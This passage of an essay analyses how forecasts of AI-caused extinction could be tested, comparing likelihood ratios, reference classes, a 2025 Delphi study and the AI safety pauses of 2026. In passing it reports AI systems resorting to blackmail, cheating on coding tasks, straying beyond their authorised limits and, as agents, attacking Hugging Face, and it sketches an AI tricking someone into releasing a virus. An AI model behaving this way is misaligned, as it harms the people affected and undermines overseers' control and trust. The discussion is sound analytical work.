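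Suppose that AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% probability of this outcome, and the experts' figure implies 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027. After almost eight decades, someone who initially considered the two figures equally credible would give 50.7% to the superforecasters' figure and 49.3% to the experts'.

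The ratios of independent observations multiply, so if strong evidence means 20 to 1, the number of non-events n has to satisfy 1.027ⁿ = 20. This gives n = ln 20 / ln 1.027, or about 112.4, so it would take 113 non-events to favour the lower figure that strongly. Waiting through 113 periods of the same length would take nearly 9,000 years. It would be more practical to find 113 unrelated dangers to which one group gives 0.38% and the other 3%. About three of them should happen if the higher figure is right, and probably none if the lower one is. But this would test whether the experts overrate rare dangers in general, and they could do that and still be right about AI.

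If AI did cause extinction, the ratio would be 3/0.38, or 7.9 to 1 in favour of the higher figure, but nobody would be left to record it. People would survive a lesser catastrophe, and the forecasts for lesser catastrophes are also easier to tell apart. The median forecasts for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, so 29 cases in which no such catastrophe happened would be enough to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower one.

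### What a quiet year counts for

Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% risk of extinction covers only a decade, but waiting would still do little to test it. If the risk is 10% and the yearly risk r is constant, then (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r is about 1.05%. A year without extinction then has a probability of 98.95%, compared with 100% if there is no risk. The ratio is 1.011, so one such year is very weak evidence against the warning. Ten such years give a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which would raise an undecided person's confidence that there is no risk from 50% to 52.6%.

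Years without a catastrophe should still lower a forecast with a fixed deadline, because less time remains. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 falls to 5.1% by September 2031. Someone who still gives 10% in 2031 for the same deadline has doubled their yearly rate, and it is fair to ask them why. But a person who says "10% within the next decade" every year moves the deadline each time, so they can keep the same number without having to explain it.

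Few people who warn about AI assume that the risk is constant. Hubinger, who worries mainly about later models, would expect the least danger in the first years. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares put all the danger after a threshold, when AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore expect every year before the threshold to pass without extinction, as sceptics do. Each such year has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them counts against the warning.

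Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are easier to test. The two people above both put the risk over a decade at 10%, but one gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving and the other 20%. Survival can't separate them, since both gave it 90%. But if the decade ends without superintelligence, the second person gave that outcome 80% and the first only 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. We would learn far more from that observation than from ten years of survival, but only about when AI becomes powerful, not about how dangerous it would be.

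Warnings are easiest to refute when they are confident and give a date. If a warning gave extinction a probability p by that date, survival past it favors a forecast of no risk over the warning by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

| Version of the warning | What would count against it | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Nothing short of proof that it is impossible | Not at all in practice |
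| 10% chance within a decade | Survival for a decade | 1.11 to 1 |
| 70% chance within three years | Survival for three years | 3.3 to 1 |
| 95% chance within a decade | Survival for a decade | 20 to 1 |
| Superintelligence will certainly kill everyone, whenever it arrives | People living on beside a superintelligence | Decisively, if the warning says how soon death should follow |
| AI systems will show a named behaviour by a named date | No system shows it by then | Depends on how likely the behaviour was otherwise |

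Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95%. That estimate would be easy to refute if it came with a date, but it has none, so survival to any given year doesn't count against it. The warning about superintelligence "whenever it arrives" can be tested only by building superintelligence, so even people who doubt the warning have a reason to look for another test.

### The demand for falsifiability

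Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a broader objection in the CNN story that Scripps News carried. She said scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become like religious arguments, and that people must be able to "prove or disprove them".

No single outcome can disprove a 10% chance of rain, or any other probability strictly between 0% and 100%, so requiring that kind of disproof would rule out ordinary forecasts too. Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate yearly probabilities of accidents that nobody has ever seen. They calculate them from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test.

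A more reasonable standard would require some observation to be less likely if the warning is true than if a competing view is. "AI could kill everyone" doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a prediction of doom without a date. Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination also fails, because ruling out any particular method would not count against it. A claim that fails may still be true, but observations can't provide much evidence either way.

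Warnings are easier to test when they describe a route to catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, told the same reporter that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that the steps must happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and that most attempts would fail. He added that the blueprints for chemical weapons are already public, but controls on materials keep people from building them. Khlaaf noted that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, and that someone had to carry the Stuxnet worm into Iran's on a USB drive. Researchers can investigate all these obstacles without waiting for a catastrophe. But Soares worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes", so evidence that one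 route is closed would hardly reassure him.

Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, make a similar objection to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory of how training gives AI its motives should make predictions about systems that people have already trained, without waiting for a superintelligence, and that this theory makes none. In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases that they take as signs of alien drives, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human. Cases collected afterwards can't settle this, because each side would have had to say beforehand which behaviour it did not expect.

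Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If that is right, the theory makes a poor prediction, which is in tension with their charge that it is unfalsifiable. That charge applies to the version of the theory with a threshold, in which a system may behave well while it is weak.

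Confident reassurance rarely meets Khlaaf's standard any better. Human extinction would refute Huang's 0%, but nobody would be alive to observe it. Each year without a catastrophe fits his forecast and fits Hubinger's nearly as well. Almost no accident could refute the claim that people will always notice problems and fix them in time, because each accident can be counted as another problem that people noticed. Barnett and colleagues make a more specific prediction. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give developers time to correct faults. A sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable systems would refute this, so their reassurance is testable in a way that Huang's is not, though the test could come too late to be useful.

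### Rival reference classes

These forecasts will take a long time to test, so many people look to the past for a base rate. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, and the choice among them can change the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

The risk may not be zero even in a class of cases where nothing terrible has ever happened. Assuming every possible rate of an event was equally plausible at the start, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of the event in the next case at 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. The table uses round counts for illustration only.

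| Reference class | Record | Suggested chance of extinction by AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Say 1,000, none of which ended humanity | 0.1% | Most could not have done so |
| Technologies that experts feared could end humanity | Say 10, none of which did | 8% | Very few cases, and membership is a matter of taste |
| Species that met a more capable one | Many large animals died out after humans arrived, while rats and chickens multiplied | Possibly tens of per cent | No species designed the one that displaced it |
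| Industrial accidents | Frequent, always with survivors | Near zero, but high for 50 deaths | Most accidents can't spread or resist repair |
| Past doomsday predictions | Say 100, all wrong | 1% | Most rested on scripture or numerology |
| Natural dangers to humanity | At least 200,000 years of survival | Below 0.1% by 2100 | Leaves out everything people make |

The first two rows apply the same rule to the same kind of evidence, but their results differ by a factor of about 80, entirely because they define the class differently. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people should start with a low estimate because most technologies are harmless. But he says counting technologies is not enough, since AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. Shendruk prefers a comparison with religions, which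 have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record is a good reason to distrust people who announce the end of the world, but a weaker reason to dismiss an argument that earlier prophets never made.

The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* proposes that estimates should start from zero, because the base rate of human extinction is zero. But calculated this way, the rate is zero for every living species, including any that will die out next year. As with Huang's 0%, no evidence could raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero.

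Long survival can still be informative if the danger stays constant. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply the calculation about quiet years to humanity's 200,000 years of survival. At a constant yearly rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. They consider it likely to be below 1 in 87,000. They stress that the bound covers only risks that humanity's ancestors also faced, which excludes nuclear war and, for the same reason, AI.

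Records of this kind also can't include the extinction of the people studying them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this point to doomsday predictions, since a correct one would have left nobody to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period and life survives one eruption in ten. In histories that still contain people, eruptions will have occurred in about one period in eleven, 5.5 times less often than the true rate. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that life would almost never last long if eruptions were so common, so its long survival is evidence that they are rare, and the two effects cancel. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from safety. Although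 only the Martian could have found Earth dead, she and an Earthling have the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the bias, and in their simplest model it changed their bounds by less than a factor of two. Commenters on Rose's 2024 forum post about Thomas's paper still disagree about whether an effect could return under unusual rules for which observers to count. Thomas's argument looks stronger, and the dispute matters little for AI because people have lived with capable AI systems for only a few years.

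### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from problems like these that governments should not act on p(doom). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a model, or subjective judgement. They think each fails for extinction by AI.

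Narayanan and Kapoor argue that induction fails because extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Tetlock has argued that even an event as unusual as Greece leaving the euro belongs to wider classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, but they think extinction by AI is much harder to fit into a useful class. In their view, none of the proposed classes is relevant to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

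Deduction can work without a record of past disasters if people have a reliable model, as they do for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers use the human brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI would need, but this requires uncertain assumptions about the brain and doesn't address loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations. Even with a good model, people would still need judgement, because they couldn't use the model to calculate the probability that it is wrong.

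That leaves subjective judgement, which varies widely. The middle half of the AI experts in the XPT gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce, with no quantitative models of what powerful AI would do.

A forecaster's track record might justify trusting her without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show whether she exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A tester would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score,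 to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters agree on 99% of questions, and because they answer different ones, luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both instead answered the same 300 questions about events whose true probability is one in a million, the forecaster who says 1% each time should expect about three to happen. If none did, the evidence against her would be about 20 to 1. A tournament could therefore detect a general habit of overestimating rare events with enough questions about them. It still couldn't show whether skill on those questions carries over to AI, which is the stronger part of the objection.

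Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward. They say that because the logarithmic score penalizes mistakes near zero so heavily, a forecaster with a range in mind will rationally choose its higher end. This is only partly right. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is the correct probability given her beliefs.

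The unreliability of these estimates matters more when people multiply them by the number of lives at stake. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 830,000. A government using cost-benefit analysis could justify very different policies with these two figures, and it can't determine from the evidence which to use. Narayanan and Kapoor add the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on openly released AI models, for example, would burden the people who benefit from those models, and those people are entitled to an explanation.

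### Replies in defence of the numbers

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, argues that probabilities for events that happen only once are a more precise way to state opinions people express anyway. People might call a mission to Mars by 2050 "unlikely" whether they put the chance at 5% or 25%, but a space agency would plan differently in the two cases. The number isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows or how much thought went into it, though anyone can ask about that. You would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin and also for a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction, even though you know much more about the first.

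He goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. This doesn't work as a general rule, because extinction before 2050, extinction between 2050 and 2100, and survival beyond 2100 can't all have a 50% chance. But his main argument doesn't need the rule, because everyone knows something relevant, such as how rarely technologies have destroyed worlds.

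Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about one-off events, but object that these particular forecasts are a poor basis for policy. The remaining disagreement is whether a poorly grounded number is better than no number. Ezra Karger argues that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. Members of Congress who hold hearings on AI risk assume the risk is large enough to deserve one, but hardly anyone at the hearings says how large they think it is. If people state their figures, others can at least see where they disagree. Karger also concedes that nobody knows how best to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, and that an official can't easily act on an unexplained number from people recruited online.

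The critics' own essay supports his point about unstated forecasts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would comfortably call optimistic. That puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%, so they too find it useful to compare such risks in numbers.

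Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, respond to the related objection that long-range forecasts soon become no better than chance. They accept that useful foresight may extend only one to five years, but argue that it could still be valuable if forecasters keep updating and governments adjust their policies in small steps. This is a good defence of the practice of forecasting, but it doesn't support an estimate for 2100, which is far outside that range.

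Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it, and a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle about who has to justify a policy, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

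## How the word "unchecked" makes a warning conditional

A forecaster estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to guess what governments and companies will do, because restrictions on AI affect that chance. A warning about unchecked AI doesn't require that guess because it describes a world in which nobody intervenes, so it can be true even if the harm never comes. A doctor who says that an infection will probably kill a patient without antibiotics isn't wrong if the patient takes them and recovers.

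A forecast of what will actually happen has to cover both worlds:

P(catastrophe) = P(unchecked) × P(catastrophe given unchecked) + P(checked) × P(catastrophe given checked)

This is the same sum as the one for rapid and slow progress, with restraint in place of pace. Here are three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of strong safeguards | Risk without them | Risk with them | Unconditional forecast |
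|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Emil | 20% | 20% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Farah | 90% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Dana and Emil agree completely about AI, but Emil's estimate is more than four times Dana's because they disagree about politics. Dana and Farah give the same estimate, even though Dana thinks safeguards cut the risk by nine-tenths and Farah thinks they are useless. A journalist who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that Dana's view of AI is closer to Farah's than to Emil's.

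Many low forecasts may resemble Dana's. Some LEAP panelists doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules, and sceptics in the 2023 study trusted people to react as dangers grew. Anyone who reasons this way can't use their low figure as an argument against regulation, because they assumed regulation would come when they chose it.

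"Unchecked" also needs a baseline. It could mean no rules at all, or only the rules that exist today, and those change.

### Two scenarios for 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is useful because the same experts judged a world with new safeguards and a world without them. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds they saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings.

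The 24 risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

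A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual, compared with five under pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
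| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The fall from 18 to five makes the mitigations look more effective than the experts thought they were. The count uses a 10% cutoff, which the researchers call a descriptive reference level, so a risk that drops from 11% to 9% leaves the count despite barely changing. With the mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, more than half of the original probability remained.

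The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability of the 18 risks, and they warn against inferring one. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they all came from the same few scenarios, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

The researchers also did not ask how likely each scenario was, so the study does not forecast what will happen. A reader who gives pragmatic mitigations a 50% chance gets about 17% for dangerous capabilities, and other probabilities give results between 12% and 21.5%. It is easy to leave out the condition. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own web summary, gives the result for 18 risks in a heading without the condition and adds "under current trajectories" only in the sentence below. Even that phrase is ambiguous,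 since the current trajectory may include governments adding rules.

The researchers kept the mitigation scenario brief because they feared that a precise one, such as one defined by a share of national income, would anchor people on a number with no clear meaning. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, so a government can't use the second column to judge whether audits would be enough or whether it would need to license developers. One participant also objected to the words "cost-effective", pointing out that people don't economise on safety in nuclear power.

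### How much of the catastrophe is money

The experts gave a single answer for each risk, covering ten kinds of harm, so it is impossible to separate deaths from financial losses. But the financial threshold is much easier to reach. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a million deaths would equal $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold.

The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after six experts tested the questionnaire, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the ceiling of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

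One panellist called the question "severely flawed". If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion. This would count as a catastrophe on the scale even if society as a whole were flourishing. The objection is good because the scale counts losses without subtracting gains. It matters most for inequality and unemployment, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, and hardly at all for engineered pandemics.

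Other anonymous comments, perhaps all by one person, put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year and claimed that cyberattacks and AI scams had already passed it. Someone who believes this should give catastrophe a probability near 100%, and a few such answers can dominate an average. If a tenth of the raters answered 100% and everyone else 5%, the mean would be 14.5%.

Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The realistic alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. Whether the formula caused those deaths depends on what it is compared with, and the questionnaire didn't specify that.

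LEAP's forecasts also suggest that the financial threshold and the way losses add up matter a great deal. Its experts' medians imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of a single AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (a quarter of the 62% chance by 2050). This is below the Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower and its financial threshold is the same. One likely reason is that the Delphi experts could add up scattered losses over five years, while LEAP required a single event. The Delphi experts may also be more worried, since they were specialists in the risks they rated and some had nominated themselves.

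### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

The sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) how a public prediction can defeat itself by changing how people behave. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would sink further into misery under capitalism. Merton suggested that socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, and that this slowed the development Marx had predicted.

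If people act on a warning and nothing terrible happens, they may have prevented the harm, or there may have been no harm to prevent. The outcome fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and no disaster followed in the new year. The fault was real. Programmers could see it in the code, and programs failed when they set the clocks forward on test machines. Some faults also remained after the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

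It is less clear that unrepaired computers would have caused a disaster. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States but had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that for most systems it would have been better to wait for failures and then fix them. The comparison is imperfect, because the less prepared countries often depended less on computers and could use software that American companies had already repaired. Still, it counts against the predictions of widespread collapse, which were probably a false alarm even though the more modest warning about date errors was right.

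The evidence about the ozone layer is much stronger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases.

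Part of the predicted harm had therefore arrived before governments acted. Measurements from research aircraft in the depleted region then showed that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose, which supported the proposed mechanism. After countries phased out the gases, atmospheric chlorine peaked and declined, and the Antarctic ozone layer began to recover. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues used a model of the atmosphere to calculate that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production of the gases had kept growing. Nobody can observe that outcome, but measurements support the chemistry behind the calculation.

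There would be no such partial damage to study before a sudden extinction. Anyone judging whether a quiet period vindicates the warnings has to rely more on the kinds of evidence available for the year 2000 problem, such as faults found in testing and comparisons with places that took fewer precautions.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The difference between the two Delphi scenarios would show the benefit of mitigation if nothing else differed between them. But governments are more likely to impose strict rules when AI looks dangerous, so learning that strict rules exist is also a reason to think the danger is greater.

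Suppose that AI is either very dangerous or fairly safe, with equal probability, and that strict rules halve the risk in both cases.

| | AI is very dangerous | AI is fairly safe | Both cases combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose strict rules | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Chance of catastrophe with strict rules | 10% | 1% | 9.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe without them | 20% | 2% | 5.3% |

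A good forecaster who doesn't know which case holds should give a 9.0% chance of catastrophe if strict rules come and 5.3% if they don't. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a reader who took them for causal effects would conclude that the rules nearly double the risk. (The combined figures weight each case by how often it occurs with or without strict rules.)

The Delphi experts probably didn't reason this way, since on average they rated every risk as less severe when they assumed mitigations. But some may have imagined governments acting only after a frightening accident, while others imagined the same world with better rules.

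LEAP's comparisons between rapid and slow progress raise the same difficulty, and the Forecasting Research Institute says these comparisons only partially identify the additional risk. For example, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Panelists with higher forecasts argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance and censorship, which would be a causal effect. But a government that had already escaped democratic control might also speed up AI progress, in which case slowing AI would protect democracy less than the forecast suggests.

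Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by specifying why the condition holds. For example, they could ask what would happen if a court struck down the rules on a procedural point, because such a ruling isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### The pauses and restrictions of 2026

By the end of 2026, companies and governments had moved somewhat away from the Delphi study's "business as usual". *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, two weeks after effectively banning it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported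 another pause in September, which covered OpenAI's latest models.

That month OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

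On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, to guard against recursive self-improvement.

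Chinese companies made changes too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. The Chinese government had proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

Not all of these measures respond to warnings about extinction. The US reviews in June concerned cybersecurity, according to Paris Guardian's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*, and OpenAI's August pause followed an attack that had already happened. The evidence behind the measures also differs. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests revealed a fault, much as programmers found date errors before 2000. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. The delay may be wise,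 but it is not evidence that the company averted anything.

LEAP's experts had expected government restrictions to take longer. Their median forecast gave a restricted first release a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

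GPT-5.6 Sol fits neither view neatly, because the company held back the model's first release at the government's request. How to classify this case depends on whether a request counts as a restriction, a question that the compulsory order against Anthropic's already public models did not raise.

### Testing a warning after people have acted on it

Nobody will be able to check the Delphi study's business-as-usual forecasts directly in 2030 if governments and companies keep adding mitigations. The mitigation scenario will be closer to what happened, but its forecasts are harder to refute. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's figures put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. A sceptic might put it at 1% in either scenario. Five years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptic by 0.99/0.785, or about 1.26 to 1, under business as usual, but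 only by 0.99/0.88, or about 1.13 to 1, with mitigations. The mitigations therefore roughly halve the weight of the evidence on a logarithmic scale.

The pauses also give both sides an excuse if no catastrophe comes. People who issued warnings can credit the pauses, and sceptics can say they were pointless. The measures people asked for in advance limit these excuses. Yudkowsky and Soares said that only an international halt would prevent extinction, and no halt has happened. If superintelligence arrives under measures like those of 2026 and people live on safely beside it, Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim that a six-week delay saved everyone. Coxon asked for less, including agreements between US companies on the pace of development. If companies make and keep such agreements and there is no catastrophe by 2030, we will learn little about whether his warning was right.

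OpenAI can keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra in confinement, but while the model is withheld, nobody can observe how millions of people would have used or misused it. Models with fewer restrictions offer a partial comparison. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers because anyone can download and modify them. Researchers could compare the damage from such models with that from restricted ones, but they would have to allow for differences in ability, since companies tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous. The comparison will also become less informative as more Chinese developers limit what their models can do.

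## What forecasting track records show

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction by AI, but many of the people who made them also answered questions that have since resolved. If either the most worried or the least worried forecasters had done much better than the other group on those questions, outsiders would have a reason to trust that group more.

### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 of the 172 XPT questions. Those 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at roughly the 3rd percentile of the participants.

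Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
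| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better in every row. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four. If it alone decided them, the evidence would be no stronger than the Olympiad row, where the ratio is 3.7 to 1. The experts also thought the Olympiad result was unlikely, giving it a probability of only 8.6%.

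The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate about AI but less accurate about the other field. The AI experts may have understood their subject better. Specialists may instead tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and have been right about AI only because it happened to advance quickly. Too few questions have been resolved to tell which explanation is right.

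### Simple rules and medians

Individual participants did no better than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

A good forecaster can score worse than a rule that always predicts no change, especially on a small number of questions about rare events. If ten unrelated events each have a true probability of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a rule that always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score and beats a forecaster who correctly says 5%. Over many such questions the forecaster wins, with an expected score of 0.0475 against 0.05 (lower is better), but that takes a long time to show. On yearly questions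 about human extinction, the rule would beat any forecaster who gave a probability above zero in every year that humanity survived.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than expertise did. The median was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, or at about the 84th percentile. The medians may also have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but they did not beat the trend rule.

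Individual errors in opposite directions cancel out in a median, which is a reason to give a group's median more weight than one person's figure, whether that person is Hubinger or Huang. But a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and most participants in both groups thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 was very unlikely.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

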